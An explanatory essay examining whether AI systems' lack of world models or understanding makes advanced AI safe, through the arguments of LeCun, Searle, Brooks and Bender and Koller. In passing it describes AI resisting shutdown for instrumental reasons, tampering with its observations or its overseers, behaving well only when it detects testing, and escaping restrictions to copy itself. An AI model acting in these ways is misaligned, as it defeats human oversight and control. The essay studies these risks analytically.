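# Do current AI systems' lack of world models or understanding limit advanced AI risk?

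## The claim and the terms it depends on

A *world model* is a system's internal representation of its surroundings and how they change, including in response to the system's own actions. Critics of current AI often say that systems such as ChatGPT and Claude have no reliable world model and do not understand the sentences they produce. Some people infer from this that *advanced AI* is not a serious danger. Advanced AI here means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including planning and research.

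Yann LeCun is probably the best-known scientist to say something close to this. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, and now chairs a start-up called AMI Labs. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." Slashdot's digest of the interview, *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, includes a comparison he likes to make: a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, and the most advanced AI systems have none of these. Two years later he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. At a meeting in Seoul that same month, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI was not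 smart enough to control humanity, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun also complained that AI which relies on learned information does not grasp the real world well enough.

These are separate remarks, and LeCun did not chain them together. Anyone who wanted to would need something like this:

1. Present AI systems have no world model or understanding (the *lack premise*).
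2. A system without a world model or understanding cannot be seriously dangerous (the *need premise*).
3. The systems that follow present ones will have the same lack, for good or for a long time (the *persistence premise*).

So advanced AI is not a serious danger, or will not be for a long time.

The conclusion requires all three premises. Without the persistence premise, the argument covers only current systems, but the conclusion is about their successors. Without the need premise, those successors might do great harm even with no world model. The lack premise matters mainly as evidence for the persistence premise. Nobody can inspect future systems, so the reason to expect them to lack world models is that present systems still lack them, after all the data and money that have gone into them. If present systems do have world models, the persistence premise has no support.

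Some people hold some of these premises without the others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus firmly accepts the lack premise but finds it alarming. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he writes that relying on systems without explicit models puts lives at risk. LeCun does not hold the persistence premise about AI in general. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes his view that scaling up language models will not, by itself, produce human-level AI, but Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* attributes to him a forecast that other designs might do so within five to ten years. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how AMI Labs is building its own "world models" with a reported $1 billion. LeCun is calm about those later machines for a different reason, which is that engineers would build guardrails into them.

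Two related conclusions are easier to support. To show that today's systems are harmless, a critic needs only the lack and need premises. To show that advanced AI is far off, a critic needs the lack and persistence premises, plus the assumption that no machine can do most human intellectual work without a world model. This second conclusion doesn't require the need premise because it isn't about danger. For example, when a researcher leaving OpenAI called for work on controlling ultra-intelligent AI, LeCun answered that we should first have "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. That is a point about timing, and a machine that is decades away may still be dangerous when it arrives. LeCun has made the two claims harder to separate by using nearly the same words for both. In 2024 he called the threat to humanity "complete B.S.", and in a talk that Brown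 University (2026) wrote up, he called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

### Language models and agents

The lack premise is mostly about *large language models*, neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is, roughly, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers in it. Training starts from an enormous stock of text, which software chops into *tokens*, meaning words or bits of words. The network takes in a stretch of text, say "Maria pushed the cup off the table and it", and outputs a probability for every token that might follow. The training program checks which token really did follow and shifts the adjustable numbers slightly, so that next time "fell" gets a little more probability and "sang" a little less. Then it does the same again, over and over, across the whole stock. The probability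 of an entire text is just the product of these small steps:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here each x is a token, and the bar means "given what came before".

Developers then train the network further by showing it examples of instructions carried out well and by using *reinforcement learning*, in which the system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody installs facts about cups and tables at any stage. But people write a great deal about what happens to things, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, suggests that a network trained to continue such writing may pick up some representation of events and their consequences. People who argue about the lack premise disagree about whether it does, and about how good the representation is.

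On its own a language model only turns text into more text. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. A language model becomes one when other software carries out parts of its output as actions (running a command, opening a web page, sending an email) and feeds the results back in as new text. The model then produces the next action, and the loop goes round until the job ends. The technical name for the rule that picks the actions is a *policy*. Zhu writes it as

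aₜ ∼ π(· | hₜ, g)

where g is the task, hₜ is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and π gives a probability for each possible next action aₜ. Nothing in this definition requires the agent to foresee what its action will bring about. A policy may be pure habit.

### What "world model" means

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup from 30 centimetres to 10 centimetres from the edge of a table. A robot with a world model can work out, before it moves, that a push of 10 centimetres would leave the cup 20 centimetres from the edge, a push of 20 would leave it at 10, and a push of 35 would put it on the floor, so it pushes 20. A robot that runs on habit copies what people in its training data did with cups when the scene looked similar. It may succeed every time on this table and then fail on a shorter one.

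Zhu writes that the meaning of "world model" "remains surprisingly ambiguous", and at least three uses matter here. In reinforcement learning, a world model is a function that takes the present state and an action and returns the next state. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write this narrow version as a learned transition function T̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), together with a second function that predicts the reward. The transition function gives probabilities for the next state because actions do not always go as planned. An agent can plan by running candidate sequences of actions through this function and picking the sequence whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. It carries out only the first action, then observes the result and replans. LeCun uses the term in roughly this way.

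Other researchers mean something that they might find inside a network although nobody put it there. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, take the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. Somewhere between image and command, the network's internal activity may contain the robot's position on a floor plan of the room. Write w for the real state of the room, α(w) for the camera image, f₁ for the first part of the network's computation and φ(w) for the position on the floor plan. The network contains a world model, on their definition, if there is a read-out g such that

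g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function g has to be simple, often no more than a weighted sum, because a complicated read-out could compute the position itself. For the model to count as learned, it must also be impossible for an equally simple read-out to recover the position directly from the image.

Under this definition, good behaviour is not enough to show that a system has a world model. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table, and it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. They also leave out actions. A network could encode the cup's distance from the edge somewhere in its activity and still be unable to predict where a push would send it. An *implicit world model* is one that training produced without anyone designing it, and that researchers have to infer from a system's behaviour or internal activity.

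Marcus, who wants AI to be built around explicit models, means something more like a record, with "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of some set of things. A database of people and their addresses qualifies, as does the part of a video game that tracks where each character is and what the hero is carrying. An entry for the cup might list its colour, contents and position, which the software overwrites after each push. A programmer can read the entry and correct it. Such a record is an *explicit world model*, one that someone built as a separate, inspectable part of the system. A simulator built as its own module is another example.

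Some world models can also be used to work out more than others. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, using the solar system as an example. A map is enough to find out which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows the planets' relative positions tomorrow. Finding out what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. So the claim that an AI system "has a world model" may be large or quite small, depending on which kind of model is meant.

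A system without a world model might instead have what Quanta Magazine describes as "bags of heuristics", scores of disconnected rules of thumb that fit particular situations and sometimes contradict each other. Mitchell gives the example of a network, built before the era of language models, that classified photographs of skin lesions. Malignant lesions in the training photographs more often had a ruler beside them, so the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer.

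The choice of sense matters because the argument is valid only if "world model" means the same thing in all three premises. A critic might support the lack premise by pointing out that developers do not build a readable record of the world into a language model. The need premise must then be about readable records too. The critic cannot defend it with the more natural claim that a machine unable to predict the consequences of its actions could not carry out a dangerous plan, because that claim is about the ability to predict, not about readable records.

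### What "understanding" means

"Understanding" also has more than one meaning. It can mean that a system has real meaning or experience behind its words, so that it has cups in mind when it produces the word "cup", or even that there is something it is like to be the system. It can also mean the ability to use knowledge correctly in new situations. A system that understands in this practical sense gets the push right for a glass bowl on a wet tray, even if its training included no such bowl.

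A critic can deny that there is any meaning behind a system's words and still accept that the system can get the push right. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, likewise treat the question of world models as going beyond basic competence with meaning. Surveys do not always make this distinction. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether some text-only models could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The wording left each researcher to decide which sense that was.

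### What kinds of danger

In an *accident*, a system does damage that nobody wanted, often because it misjudges the situation, as when the robot treats a cup of hot tea as an empty one. *Misuse* is when a person uses a system to cause harm, such as by breaking into a company's computers. *Loss of human control* is when a system pursues something its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. LeCun's remarks in Seoul were about loss of control, but the need premise as stated also covers accidents and misuse. A critic can narrow the premise to loss of control, but the conclusion then narrows to the claim that advanced AI will not escape human control.

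*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard because training relies on what developers can measure or score, which may leave out part of what they want. For example, a robot scored only on how few cups are left on a table can get a perfect score by sweeping them all onto the floor.

*Instrumental convergence* is the argument that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources, keep control and avoid shutdown. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could succeed after being turned off. On this argument, an agent could resist shutdown without fearing death. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has given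 a related warning about machines with their own "preservation goals".

The argument assumes that the agent can predict, at least roughly, what would happen if someone shut it down. To do this, the agent needs a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. This requirement is a large part of the need premise's appeal, because an agent that could not make the prediction would not have this particular reason to resist shutdown.

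## Searle and Brooks in 2014: does danger require a mind?

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what could happen if machines became smarter than people in nearly every way. His favourite example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as it can. Once clever enough, it predicts that people will try to stop it from turning the galaxy into paperclips, so it gets rid of them first. Elon Musk cited the book, Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears, and the press covered the story.

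Two well-known sceptics replied that autumn. The philosopher John Searle reviewed the book in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, in the October 9 issue of The New York Review of Books. A month later the roboticist Rodney Brooks published an essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Both told readers not to worry about malevolent machines and relied on some form of the need premise. But they meant different things by "understanding". Searle thought no computer could understand anything just by running a program, while Brooks thought engineers might well build a machine that understands the world, but that it would probably take them centuries.

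### The Chinese room and the pocket calculator

Searle's view goes back to a thought experiment he published in 1980. He imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English and a supply of Chinese symbols, which he cannot read. People outside pass in more symbols, he looks up what to do with them, and he passes symbols back. In the version on MIT's open learning site, someone asks for his favourite colour, and the rules lead him to reply that it is blue, though he also likes green a lot. The answer is as good as a native speaker's, but Searle does not know that the question was about colours.

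He argues that a computer is in the same position. It manipulates symbols according to rules about their form, and if following such rules doesn't give Searle an understanding of Chinese, running a program doesn't give a computer one either. In his view, the computer lacks *intentionality*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains as being about something, as a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Many philosophers disagree. Some say that Searle may not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and symbols does. Others think that a program could produce understanding without consciousness, which Searle rejects in his later work, where he ties the two together.

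The question of danger doesn't require anyone to settle that dispute. The thing to notice is that the Chinese coming out of the room is perfect. Searle built the example that way, to show that perfect answers are compatible with no understanding at all. (The octopus in a later thought experiment is different, because it eventually has to give an answer that it can't.)

The 2014 review adds a point about computation itself. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes the passage at length. When a person adds 2 and 2, Searle writes, the adding is real whatever anyone else thinks about it. When a pocket calculator does the sum, all that really happens is a series of electrical changes, and these count as addition only because people read them that way. Money works similarly, since a banknote is worth something only because people treat it as money. Searle's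 full argument against Bostrom then goes roughly like this:

1. What happens in a computer is a series of physical events. It counts as calculating, believing or wanting only because people interpret it so.
2. Real beliefs, desires and motives don't depend on anyone's interpretation, and only a conscious being has them.
3. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
4. So a computer has no real beliefs, desires or motives, however clever it seems.
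5. Nothing can set out on its own to destroy us unless it has real beliefs, desires and motives.

So superintelligent computers that rise up and kill us "all by themselves" are "not a real danger".

Searle's argument doesn't depend on how good computers are, so if it was sound in 2014, better computers won't change that. He did leave two possibilities open. The first is misuse, since he found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human in sight. The second is that an artificial brain might be conscious, even if it were made of materials quite different from a real brain's. It would have to reproduce whatever in the brain causes consciousness, just as an artificial heart pumps real blood without containing any muscle. A computer simulation of a heart pumps nothing. Searle's claim is therefore only about computers running programs.

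### Must malice be real?

The problem is with the fifth step. Searle anticipated the objection that the right behaviour is enough. He agreed that it is enough for flying planes, driving cars and winning at chess, where it makes no difference whether the computer is conscious. But he thought the fear of a machine that destroys us out of malice was different, because the malice would have to be real, and it can't be real without consciousness.

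If computers cannot hate, we need not fear their malice. But the danger from Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't depend on hatred. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied to both sceptics in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). MIRI points out that Bostrom defines superintelligence in a way that is "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote that names Searle, Bostrom adds that whether a machine could have true intentionality "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". Searle's review does not mention either passage.

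The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, wrote that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Driving cars and flying planes are two of Searle's three examples of tasks for which nobody cares whether the computer is conscious, and a computer's mistake in either can kill people. Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe even though it did not suspect them of ill will. Hibbard also describes two ways a more capable system could go wrong without malice. It might interfere with its own observations so that they show nothing wrong, or it might interfere with the source of its approval, which could mean changing people if they are that source.

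Four years before Searle's review, the philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not anything inside them counted as thought. He was considering the objection that a machine might duplicate all of our behaviour and still lack consciousness, understanding and intentionality. He disagreed, because he thought that a system with the same internal computational structure as a person would also have a mind. But he set the disagreement aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs.

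In 2012, faulty code caused the trading algorithms of Knight Capital, an American firm, to make millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes, which cost the company $440 million. MIRI cites this case against Searle, and it shows that software can do enormous damage without wanting anything. I doubt it would have persuaded him, since he could reply that a calculator can malfunction too.

 

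The program did not pursue an end against people who were trying to stop it, and that is what Bostrom's readers were afraid of.

Searle's own chess example is a better test. He argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of its queen, its opponent or anything else. MIRI responds by imagining you trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush you. You would care much more about which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about, and how good it is at bringing them about, than about whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

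In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grants Searle the Chinese room argument. Chess programs adjust how they evaluate positions by playing huge numbers of games against themselves. A program might develop a marked tendency to put both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Searle would have to say that the program has no real desire to put them there. Häggström is willing to call it a "z-desire" instead (the z is for zombie), but points out that the rooks go to the c-file anyway. Likewise, if a paperclip machine formed a z-desire to wipe out humanity, its lack of a real desire would not protect us.

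Searle could not consistently reply that a machine without real understanding would never get that good at anything much broader than chess. As Häggström notes, Searle admitted that a program might in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain, which includes planning wars. So the need premise fails if "understanding" means having real meaning or experience behind one's words, because on Searle's own account a system could in principle lack that and still do whatever a dangerous person can do.

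Searle's defenders tend to compare computers to ordinary tools. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, the political theorist Peter Levine says that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs, because none of them want anything. He may be right that computers lack desires, but a chess program, unlike a table, chooses its moves in response to its opponent's.

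Some people who agree with Searle about machines are still worried. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, wrote to The New York Review of Books that digital systems cannot think or know. He saw the pressing problem as what "our environments are gradually enabling them to achieve". J. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths in London, sees strong grounds for believing that computers will never replicate all human cognitive faculties, but thinks they may still threaten humanity's existence.

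Consciousness might still make some difference to the danger. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that an AI that believed it was conscious could decide that its own welfare outweighs ours, and that morality therefore permits it to kill us. An AI with good reason to think it was unconscious would not have that motive. This is about the closest the recent literature comes to supporting Searle. But removing that motive would prevent only one kind of disaster, and the paper accepts that problems of alignment and safety would remain.

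### What Brooks thought a malevolent AI would need

Brooks came to the subject as an engineer. He had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His 2014 argument has these steps:

1. Recent progress lets machines sort things into classes, such as photographs with and without cats.
2. It does not tell them what a cat is, give them goals, or enable them to work out when their knowledge applies and what would follow if it were false.
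3. A malevolent AI would need all of that. It would also need a direct understanding of the world, "dexterous hands and/or other tools" with which to outdo people, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them.
4. Each of these is much harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch, which engineers managed only after a century of powered flight. Faster computers will not supply them by themselves.

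So malevolent AI is "most likely, centuries" away, and worrying about it now is a waste of time.

Brooks's main example was the Roomba, which he thought had perhaps more volition than any other robot in the world. It could find its way around rearranged furniture and circle a dirty patch until the dirt was gone. But it did not know that humans exist, and it treated a person in its path as another obstacle.

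Brooks's argument is mostly about competence. His phrase "sentient volitional intelligence" sounds like Searle, but we can observe whether a robot recognises people. Evidence can therefore count against Brooks's argument, whereas no achievement by a computer could have counted against Searle's. The point about malice also weakens Brooks's argument less than Searle's. His requirements still have force without the word "malevolent", because even an indifferent paperclip machine would have to understand people fairly well to outwit them.

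The weak part of Brooks's argument was his timescale. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded, "No one knows, they just guess." He then told everybody to relax, and said that with spectacular luck we might have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. Sotala found this odd, because if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody can know that it is far away. MIRI compares Brooks to someone in 1850 who has seen many flying machines fail. That person could reasonably doubt that anyone would fly within 60 years, but had no grounds for confidence that flight was centuries away. Even if general AI were 200 years away, there would be reason to start on safety early if safe general AI were 250 years away.

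### How the requirements have fared

Twelve years on, several of Brooks's requirements are easy to check. He said that deep learning was little help in knowing that cats and dogs are more like each other than like salamanders. Any current chatbot can explain this, and can also say what would follow if cats laid eggs. Brooks also listed goals, and developers now routinely run language models as agents with tasks to finish. Searle's question is whether an agent *wants* to finish its task, but a developer who needs a bug fixed can ignore that question.

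In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that language models have not learned facts about the world, only which word is likely to come next. That describes how developers train the models, but it doesn't settle what the models had to learn to predict well. He has better evidence that the models are unreliable. When he first used ChatGPT, for a programming job on Apple's chips, it gave him detailed instructions that relied on library functions that did not exist. He also credits the newer coding assistants with "real progress", so this failing has turned out to be a matter of degree.

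Brooks has been right about hands. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to stay "pathetic" next to human hands beyond 2036. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he reports that nobody has yet demonstrated a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps in it. But the 2014 requirement was for hands "and/or other tools", and software can act through computers instead, as Claude models did when they broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026.

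Direct understanding of the world is a more mixed case. Brooks still sees no agent that keeps track, as people do, of what has changed since yesterday and what will probably be the same tomorrow. One of his own examples shows why this is not reassuring. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis kept asking human staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked junctions across the city. A better grasp of the situation would have made the taxis less hazardous, so for accidents the need premise has the relationship between understanding and danger backwards.

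In 2014 Brooks expected that even the robots of the 2040s "probably won't really be aware of us in any serious way". Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes models that can identify themselves and their maker and can recognise when someone is testing them. A system that can tell when people are watching could behave well only at those times, and it wouldn't need to be conscious to do so. This awareness of us is far from enough to outwit humanity, but it directly affects how well people can control AI. Brooks now looks for a robot with "any real idea" of its own existence, or of humans as a six-year-old understands them, and he does not expect one before 2050. The word "real" raises Searle's problem again. If it means conscious, we will have no way to test whether a robot has met the standard. If it means able to do what six-year-olds do, language models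 already exceed the standard in conversation, while robots fall far below it in a kitchen.

Brooks correctly predicted in 2018 that some big new thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, but admits he had no idea that it would be language models. He told Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* in 2025 that their command of language was astonishing, and that few people would have believed it possible ten years earlier. Just before that time, he had said malevolent AI was centuries away. Since the field did not foresee what AI would do within a decade, it was in no position to vouch for the next few hundred years.

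Brooks still thinks the machines lack understanding, but his advice has changed too. In 2014 he treated that lack as a reason to relax. Now he says that developers cannot simply release language models as they come out of training, and that useful ones will need a lot of machinery around them to keep them "boxed in". He remains optimistic mostly because he expects AI to spread slowly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he argues that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, because businesses are slow to rebuild themselves around it, and he dismisses a reader's suggestion that AI might be quicker. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic upheaval. It is a weaker argument against the risk of losing control of AI, since an agent that has escaped its restrictions can copy itself or break into other machines without waiting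 for any business to adopt it. Brooks himself notes that extra copies of a program cost nothing to make, and that thousands of existing machines can run it.

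## The octopus thought experiment: can text alone teach meaning?

Searle assumed that his Chinese room gave perfect answers. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) used a story about an octopus to argue that a machine that had learned only from text could not keep giving perfect answers. Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, are computational linguists. Other researchers had begun to describe language models such as GPT-2 as "understanding" language, which Bender and Koller thought was a mistake.

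Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands. Each finds a telegraph, and they type messages to each other over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if it were B.

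O passes for B in small talk. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. O has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. But it has noticed that these words appear in the same sorts of messages as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, although any meaning in the reply comes from her. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. O cannot help, and Bender and Koller write that it would fail to pass for B at this point if A survived long enough to notice the deception.

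### The argument

Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language, namely what the speaker is trying to get across or get done, which they call the *communicative intent*. They write it as

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. The pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means working back from e to i. The argument is then short:

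1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something that isn't language.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Nothing can learn a relation from data that shows only one side of it.
4. So a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller give a second example, in which a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. The model is then asked to run one. They call this test "ridiculous" and "patently unfair" to make the point that the code alone doesn't include the information the model would need. They add that children don't learn language from form alone either, since Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it.

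The bear example adds a separate claim that a system without meaning will eventually be detected. The stated reason is that people always have new things to talk about, so O would have to "memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". Searle's argument did not need this claim. It is a prediction about performance, and it could be false even if all four steps above are correct.

Bender and Koller recognized that a system might perform a task well without understanding. Some researchers were training translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, without indicating which sentences matched. Bender and Koller wrote that if those systems became as good as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, and perhaps the lesson would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who gives it every time a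 machine succeeds can no longer use the argument about meaning to predict what machines will fail at.

### How the predictions turned out

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency as a prompt. One reply was to punch the bear and run to the store. Another was to hold the sticks overhead until "your heart will stop". They also had GPT-2 complete the sentence "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They concluded that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

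That was their most easily checked prediction, and it failed within months. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year and trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few worked examples.

Any chatbot of late 2026 can also give A sensible advice about the bear. This is weak evidence, since the web is full of advice about bears. The coconut catapult is a better test because A has only just invented it. The prediction has done badly here too. Current models find faults in programs written that morning, and in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They could not have memorised those answers. Bender and Koller overlooked the possibility that a system might learn general rules from text and use them to answer new questions.

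None of this refutes step 4. The systems of 2026 have had a lot of training besides predicting text, so their successes don't show what text alone can teach. GPT-3's arithmetic is better evidence, but a defender could still say that it produced the right numerals without knowing what they stood for.

### Does meaning have to come from outside the text?

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject step 1. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people don't ground directly in perception either. Much of what anyone knows about quarks is how they relate to other concepts, such as protons and charge, and a machine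 can learn those relations from text.

Bender and Koller had already replied that such relations only link language to more language, and so leave out what people use language for. Their reply is stronger for words like "coconut" than for words like "quark". You could learn from text that a coconut is brown, hairy and about as big as a head, but this helps you pick one out of a pile of fruit only if you can already connect "brown" and "hairy" to something you see. At least some words have to be connected directly to what we perceive before other words can be connected through them.

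In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen point out that you can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because you belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. They argue that a language model's words may refer in much the same way, since the model learned from text that community wrote. If they are right, O's "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though O couldn't recognise one.

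This reply sets a fairly low bar for meaning. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models produce meaningful text. These are old, simple programs that choose each word based on which words usually follow the previous few. An n-gram model can't plan, so if its text has meaning, producing meaningful text is not evidence of ability. The claim that language models' words refer therefore doesn't imply that the models are powerful, and it could be true even if Brooks was right about competence.

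In a 2023 paper also described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Pavlick thinks the dispute is ultimately empirical. In this view, researchers should check whether a model's internal representations have the structure that grounding (the connection between words and the things they are about) is supposed to provide.

Changes in training have since made step 2 out of date. Bender and Koller applied their conclusion only to systems trained purely to predict text. They accepted that a system might learn meaning from photographs paired with text, or from records of which conversations succeeded, as far as these reveal what speakers intend. Developers now also train models with captioned pictures, people's ratings of answers, and tools. The Java example was unfair because the model was never shown a program running. A model in training may now write a program, run it, read the error message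 and try again, and it receives a score at the end.

Plain text also isn't quite the pure form, stripped of meaning, that the argument needs it to be. GitHub is full of unit tests, which are short pieces of code recording what output another piece of code should give. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary, because a text predictor that reaches a line checking that add(3, 5) equals something has to predict 8, and training rewards that prediction whether or not anyone designed it to recognize unit tests. Recipes, repair logs and physics exercises with answers at the back are similar.

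The octopus argument can support the persistence premise only for systems that learn from text alone, and developers are building systems that learn from more than text. For text-only systems, it seems to be an unusually good reason to expect the same lack in later ones, because its conclusion is that no amount of text is enough to teach meaning.

### Right definitions, wrong uses

A better reason to doubt that good answers show understanding in the practical sense comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which begins by asking why exams work on people. If someone can define a haiku, we trust them to recognise one. People misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. So a few well-chosen questions, which the paper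 calls a *keystone*, are enough to test whether a person understands the whole concept.

Let f(x) be a learner's verdict on whether x is a correct use of the concept, let f\* be the right verdict, and let S be the keystone. The learner has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, when

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

A language model could pass a test of a concept and still have the concept wrong. A keystone rules this out for people, but it does so for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

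Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write its own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

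The models got 40% of the writing and editing tasks wrong. When judging examples, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, which is poor for a system that has just given the correct definition. The paper reports this error rate as 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

In another test, the researchers asked each model for an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether its answer was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, as many as any model in the study.

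These failure rates are hard to interpret because the paper gives no human score for the same tasks. It relies instead on examples of mistakes that, in the researchers' view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of the marking also depended on judgement, such as whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't show how often a model from late 2026 would fail.

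The point about exams doesn't depend on the rates. Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI agent understands that a file is confidential, and asks it to explain what "confidential" means. A person who explained it well would probably know not to email the file to a stranger, but an agent might explain it equally well and then send the email. So if potemkin understanding is common, it makes accidents more likely, and harder to foresee because the agent will have passed the test. It can also make models look more dangerous than they are, since a model that answers exam questions about viruses may be of little use in a laboratory.

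### What the "stochastic parrots" paper warned about

In 2021 Bender took the octopus argument into a more famous paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means governed by chance), which she wrote with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two others. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language by probability, "without any reference to meaning". They also say that its text is not grounded in "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That reason supports the claim about meaning much better than the claim about world models, since a network might learn a world model because it helps to predict text, without sharing thoughts with anyone.

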